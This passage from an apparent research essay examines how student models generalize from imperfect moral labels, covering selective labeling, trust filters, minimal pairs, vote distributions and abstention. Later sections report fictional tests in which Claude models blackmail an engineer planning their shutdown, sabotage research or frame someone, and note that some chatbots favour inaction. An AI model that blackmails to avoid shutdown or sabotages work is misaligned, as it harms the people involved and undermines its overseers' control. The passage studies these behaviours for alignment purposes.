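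Copies of one pretrained student would then train with identical settings, each on a different set of supervisor labels. Another copy would train on correct labels to estimate the student's maximum accuracy. A further copy would answer after seeing a few randomly labeled examples, which would show how much of the student's accuracy came from knowing the format. Without this last comparison, the experiment couldn't distinguish a student that learned from the supervisor's labels and improved on them from one that ignored them and used what it already knew.

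Finally, researchers would group the test cases in two ways. They would group them by how much the annotators agree, for example above 95 percent, between 80 and 95, and below 80. They would also group them by closeness to the boundary, which they could measure as the share of a case's neighbors whose correct label differs from its own. The two groupings overlap, but a case can have high agreement and still be close to the boundary. For example, nearly everyone may agree that breaking a promise to save a life isn't wrong, even though the neighboring cases are broken promises that are wrong.

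An average can hide exactly the result we care about. Suppose there are 1,000 moral test cases, 850 of them clear and 150 contested, with the following numbers of right answers:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases (850) | 710 | 800 | 820 | 0.82 |
| Contested cases (150) | 90 | 66 | 100 | −2.4 |
| All cases (1,000) | 800 | 866 | 920 | 0.55 |

The student's overall accuracy rises from 80 to 86.6 percent, recovering more than half of the gap, but its accuracy on contested cases falls from 60 to 44 percent. On those cases, it might have corrected 20 of the supervisor's 60 mistakes and replaced 44 of the supervisor's 90 right answers with wrong ones. Someone who filtered out the contested cases would report a rise from 83.5 to 94.1 percent and miss this drop.

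The figure of −2.4 looks dramatic because the ceiling on contested cases is only 10 answers above the supervisor. Researchers should therefore also report how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrected and how many new ones it introduced. These counts would distinguish a student that rarely departs from its supervisor from one that makes many changes, half of them bad, even though both have the same accuracy.

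Detecting such a loss takes more contested cases than most benchmarks contain. If the student changes whether the answer is right on a share *s* of the cases, and its net loss is *d*, the number of cases needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5 percent significance level is about

7.8 × (s − d²) / d²

For a loss of 5 percentage points with a quarter of the cases changing, this comes to about 780 cases. Comparing the moral loss with the factual one requires roughly twice as many in each set. If only one case in ten is contested, researchers would have to deliberately collect extra contested cases, then weight the results to reflect how common they are.

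The neighborhood explanation predicts that, with random mistakes, the student will correct clear moral cases about as well as clear factual ones, and that its new mistakes will be concentrated near the boundary in both sets. If the student did worse on moral cases even far from the boundary, sudden changes of label would not be the reason. More likely, it would have learned the moral distinctions less well before training began. If the student did equally well near the boundary, it could presumably tell the true exceptions apart. If it improved on clear cases but got worse on contested ones, it would be better on average but worse where people most need good judgment.

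## What to do where moral labels lack the needed structure

Before training a model on moral labels, a developer can estimate how common boundary cases are and whether the supervisor's mistakes are scattered or systematic. Together, these estimates suggest what to do.

| | Scattered mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Few boundary cases | Rely on correction | Change the labels: get new ones for the kind of case the supervisor misjudges |
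| Many boundary cases | Change the labels: have several people label minimal pairs | Leave the decision to people |

How many boundary cases count as few depends on the supervisor, because the correction bound allows far fewer when the supervisor makes more mistakes.

To find out whether the mistakes are systematic, the developer needs trusted labels for a few hundred randomly chosen cases that are kept out of training. If the trained student repeats most of the supervisor's mistakes on these cases, they are systematic for that student. The check only works if the people who supply the trusted labels don't share the supervisor's bias. If they can't agree because their values differ, the table doesn't apply, and the student should report the disagreement instead of settling it.

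### Using only the labels that look reliable

One way to change the labels is to use the supervisor's only where the student doesn't already know the answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on science questions and two kinds of reading questions. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the correction theorem.) Their method has four steps:

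1. The student answers questions from another dataset with known answers, in this case school science questions.
2. It learns to predict from a question alone whether it will get the answer right.
3. On the new questions, its own answer becomes the training label wherever it gives itself more than an 80 percent chance of being right.
4. Everywhere else it uses the supervisor's label, moved slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

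With a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, this recovered 71, 41 and 45 percent of the performance gap on the three datasets, compared with 45, 18 and 21 percent for plain training. But a student that learned to predict its own success and still trained on every supervisor label recovered 64, 33 and 30 percent, so a good part of the gain didn't come from choosing labels.

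The adjustment toward similar questions assumes that neighbors deserve the same label, which is false for the promise broken to save a life. It is a gentle adjustment, though:

new label = 0.9 × supervisor label + 0.1 × average label of similar cases

Even if every similar case is labeled "wrong", the formula can overturn a "not wrong" label only if the supervisor was less than about 56 percent sure of it, so exceptions the supervisor is confident about remain.

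Step 2 is harder to apply to morality. Correct labels exist mainly for clear cases, so the student would learn to predict which of its answers are correct on clear cases and then apply that prediction to contested ones. Lang, Huang and Li tested how well this kind of prediction transfers by measuring how often it ranks a question the student gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 50 percent. After training on school science, the prediction scored 89 percent on other science questions but 48 percent on mathematics problems. The student's output would not reveal such a failure, because it would still give high scores to some questions and low scores to others.

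Selective training can also replace the supervisor's values without anyone noticing. Suppose the supervisor thinks we owe a great deal to family and labels the refusal to lend a brother money "wrong". The student has learned from clear cases that its verdicts usually match the majority's, so it confidently labels the refusal "not wrong" and trains on that label instead. Its accuracy rises when measured against the majority's verdicts. A developer who wants to serve this supervisor should show the supervisor a random sample of the labels the student overrode and count how many the supervisor would withdraw on reflection.

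*Trust Functions* estimates the supervisor's reliability instead of the student's. It uses a small network that takes as input the supervisor's internal state just as the supervisor finishes its answer. In the chess experiment, 95 percent of the labels the network selected for training were correct. The network worked on new datasets with the same kind of question and answer, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The method only works when the supervisor is a model, since nobody can read a human annotator's internal state in this way.

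In chess, some of the labels that the network treated as reliable contradicted the answer key. An engine rated many of these moves as stronger than the official answers, and students did slightly worse when the official answers replaced them, so the network had sometimes found mistakes in the key. If the network treated a moral label as reliable when it contradicted the majority, there would be no equivalent of the engine to check whether the label was right.

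The selected chess puzzles were also easier than average. With moral labels, selecting easy cases can raise the average accuracy of the data without correcting any labels. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 cases, getting 95 percent of the 800 clear cases right and 60 percent of the 200 disputed ones. Its labels are 88 percent accurate overall. If a filter keeps only 700 clear cases, accuracy rises to 95 percent, but the student gets no training on disputed cases. In one *Trust Functions* test, a filter set to allow at most 10 percent errors kept only 16 percent of the data. Developers should therefore report how many disputed cases a filter removed and test the student on unfiltered cases.

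A filter can keep some of the hard cases. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, trained a model to judge steps of biological reasoning, using labels that several supervisor models produced and no expert checked. They sorted the steps into four groups by whether the supervisors agreed about the step itself and whether they agreed about the 20 most similar steps. Training on the steps with both kinds of agreement, about 62 percent of the labels, worked almost as well as training on all of them. Steps that the supervisors disagreed about, but whose neighbors they agreed about, were of little use alone but helped when added to this group. Training on 100,000 examples chosen to balance the four groups worked slightly better than training on the full 351,000.

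This way of sorting has an advantage for moral exceptions because it depends on whether supervisors agree about each neighbor, not on whether the neighbors have the same label. If everyone excuses the rescuer and condemns the nine people who stayed at home, the rescue counts as reliable and stays in the training data. But an omission that every supervisor wrongly excuses also stays in. Chan and colleagues' proof also assumes that neighbors share the right label, and they tested the method only on biology.

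### Choosing data in which easy and hard features overlap

When a supervisor can't recognize a morally important feature, a developer can look for cases that contain both that feature and one the supervisor does recognize. Shin and colleagues' theory of overlap density explains why such cases help, and their paper includes a procedure for finding them.

The procedure first separates out the cases on which the supervisor is unsure, which probably contain only hard features. Among the rest, the cases whose internal representations align most closely with those of the first group are probably overlapping cases, which contain both easy and hard features. To choose between several sources of data, the developer draws a small batch from each and estimates the source's share of overlapping cases. The developer then draws each further batch from the source with the highest estimate, after adding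 a bonus for sources that have had few draws.

Shin and colleagues applied the first part to 19 datasets. These are the average counts for four of them, each with 5,000 training cases:

| | Easy features only | Both | Hard features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 744 | 3,850 | 407 |
| Questions about social situations | 998 | 1,578 | 2,424 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 296 | 1,976 | 2,729 |
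| Choosing the ending of a passage | 499 | 1,545 | 2,957 |

Reviews have far more overlap than chatbot preferences, which may help explain why students correct sentiment labels more easily. But choosing the ending of a passage has even less overlap than preferences, so a lack of overlap isn't unique to questions about values. The preference data also still has nearly 2,000 overlapping cases for a student to learn from.

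Choosing between sources improved results on some datasets, such as the product reviews, but not all. In simulations, the benefit shrank when the procedure misclassified cases with only hard features as overlapping, because the labels on those cases were mostly noise. Misclassifying easy cases as overlapping did little harm until about 30 percent of the selection was wrong. Beyond that point, the student relied too heavily on easy features.

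The procedure assumes that a supervisor is unsure about cases it can't judge, which may not hold for moral labels. A supervisor that confidently excuses every harmful omission gives no sign of difficulty. The procedure may then classify omissions as overlapping cases and recommend collecting more of them, even though the supervisor would give each one the same wrong label.

### Labeling pairs near the boundary

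If boundary cases are common, human effort is most useful on minimal pairs. An annotator starts with a case close to the boundary, such as one where the student's verdict varies between runs, and changes one feature that might matter. Several other people then label both versions without seeing them side by side. The annotator repeats the change in other stories, because a feature's effect can depend on its context.

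With the ten broken promises, a student that ignores people's reasons can answer "wrong" every time and contradict only one label. If annotators write a rescue version of each of the nine lazy cases, there are nine "wrong" labels and ten "not wrong" ones. A student that ignores the reasons must then contradict at least nine of the 19 labels, so training pushes it hard toward taking them into account.

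But pairs are sensitive to careless labels. If each label has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, both are right in only 64 percent of pairs. In another 32 percent, one wrong label gives both versions the same label, which teaches the student that the feature doesn't matter. Taking the majority of five independent votes on each version raises the share of pairs with two correct labels to 89 percent.

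No experiment described here compares this use of human effort with labeling the same number of random cases, so the only support for it is the arithmetic. A test made of similar pairs would also miss two of its risks. A student that has seen hundreds of rescues may learn that broken promises are usually excusable, so the test should include ordinary cases in their usual proportions. Annotators can also vary only the features they think of, so if none considers whether someone caused harm or let it happen, no pair will expose a bias about omissions.

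### Training on the whole split of opinion

When people disagree about values, a majority label hides the disagreement, and with few votes it may not match the majority view in the community. If 60 percent of a community would say "not wrong" and 40 percent "wrong", a majority of eight randomly chosen voters will say "wrong" 17 percent of the time, and the vote will tie another 23 percent of the time.

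Lourie and colleagues recommend training on the vote counts instead. This requires keeping the number of votes for each verdict and changing the formula that scores the model's predictions, which takes one line of code. They also advise adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it is right, and judging the model by how close its predicted vote shares are to the actual ones.

Suppose 60 percent of people judge the refusal to lend the brother money "not wrong" and 40 percent judge it "wrong". A prediction of 60 percent "not wrong" then has a cross-entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 95 percent has a cross-entropy of 1.23 (lower is better). Training a student on these shares therefore rewards it for predicting the split. If it trained on the majority label alone, it would score best by predicting 100 percent "not wrong".

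A label distribution can still mislead. If nine out of ten annotators excuse harmful omissions, the student will learn to report that 90 percent of people excuse them, and a user may take this as moral advice. A 60 to 40 split may also come from a missing fact, such as whether the brother has stopped gambling. And combining two communities that each agree internally can produce an even split that describes neither. Developers can reduce these problems by asking annotators what facts they lack and recording who voted.

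### Letting the student abstain

A student can also decline to give a verdict, either because people are divided or because it can't confidently predict what they think. Lourie and colleagues' form of prediction distinguishes these cases, which call for different responses. If the student confidently predicts an even split, it can describe the disagreement and the reasons on each side. If it can't confidently predict whether nearly everyone would condemn an act or nearly everyone would excuse it, it should pass the case to a person, whose verdict can become a new training label.

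To decide when the student should answer, developers can borrow the rule that *Trust Functions* uses to filter labels. They choose a confidence threshold, test the student on trusted cases above it, and calculate

highest plausible error = observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where *n* is the number of trusted cases above the threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the true error is higher. With an observed error of 5 percent and δ at 0.05, it takes about 600 trusted cases to show that the error is below 10 percent. The guarantee assumes that the developers fixed the threshold in advance and that later cases resemble the trusted ones.

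Abstaining does not protect against biased answers that the student is confident in. It can also make a student look better than it is, because a student that declines every contested question will be right about nearly everything it answers. Accuracy means little unless it is reported with the share of questions the student answered, separately for clear and contested cases.

Declining to answer is not always neutral. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague today may do nothing if the chatbot gives no answer. Cheung and colleagues found that some chatbots already favor inaction more than people do. Frequent abstention could also favor inaction, and this would not appear in a count of wrong verdicts.

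### Teaching reasons

All of these remedies still require the student to generalize from labels on individual cases. The alternative is to teach it why some acts are better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Anthropic's Claude models, which had behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use the affair as blackmail. The other tests offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

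Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered this rate only to 15 percent. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still resisted but more often explained why, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Since the assistant acted properly in both sets of responses, the difference probably came from the explanations.

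They also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These aren't much like the tests, where the model itself is tempted and has to act. Yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests, reducing misbehavior to around 1 percent. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training.

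Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of bad behavior. Anyone who looked only at the test scores would have wrongly thought the problem solved. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits.

In another experiment, the model trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

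Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, including why they rejected the alternative, and a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations, the two usually did about equally well, though the first did better on a blackmail test. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

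This could be because OpenAI used one narrow kind of document and deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow, while Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about a whole character with other training. But the Anthropic results may not be typical of Anthropic's own models. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts could be right if teaching a model reasons only sometimes carries over to new situations.

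### Can principles make cases alike?

Cases that differ on the surface might still be similar in the principles behind them. Advising a user not to deceive an auditor and refusing to blackmail an engineer share little wording, but the same reason supports both: a good goal doesn't justify getting around legitimate oversight. If the student represents cases by such reasons, it will treat these two as similar, and what it learns about one can affect the other. The success of the advice data fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the training made the model more cautious in general. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

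Their tests also leave out the cases that make moral labeling difficult. Hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer, so the results show that a model can apply an accepted principle in a new setting, but not that it can tell when an exception is justified. The principle "keep your promises unless a life is at stake" gives the right answer in the rescue case, but it doesn't settle what to do when keeping a promise to one friend would cause a smaller harm to another. As the casuists observed, people who agree about such a case may still give different principles for it. To test whether reasons help, the matched experiment could train another copy of the student on the same labels with reasons attached and compare the two copies on boundary cases.

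Teaching principles also changes who the supervisor is. Kutasov and colleagues' model learned from answers that another copy of Claude had rewritten to fit a document by its developer, rather than by correcting mistaken labels. A mistake in such a document can do more damage than a mistaken label. For example, the principle "letting harm happen is never as bad as causing it" would affect how the model judges every omission, however different the stories. But people can notice and object to a written principle more easily than the same bias spread over 200 labels.

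A model may also learn to state a principle without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after the constitutional training, the beliefs the model reported as Claude's still differed from those it reported as its own. Their models' answers about values did correlate with behavior on the blackmail test, but a good explanation of a principle is not enough to show that the model will follow it. Developers also need to check the model's verdicts and actions in situations unlike those it trained on.
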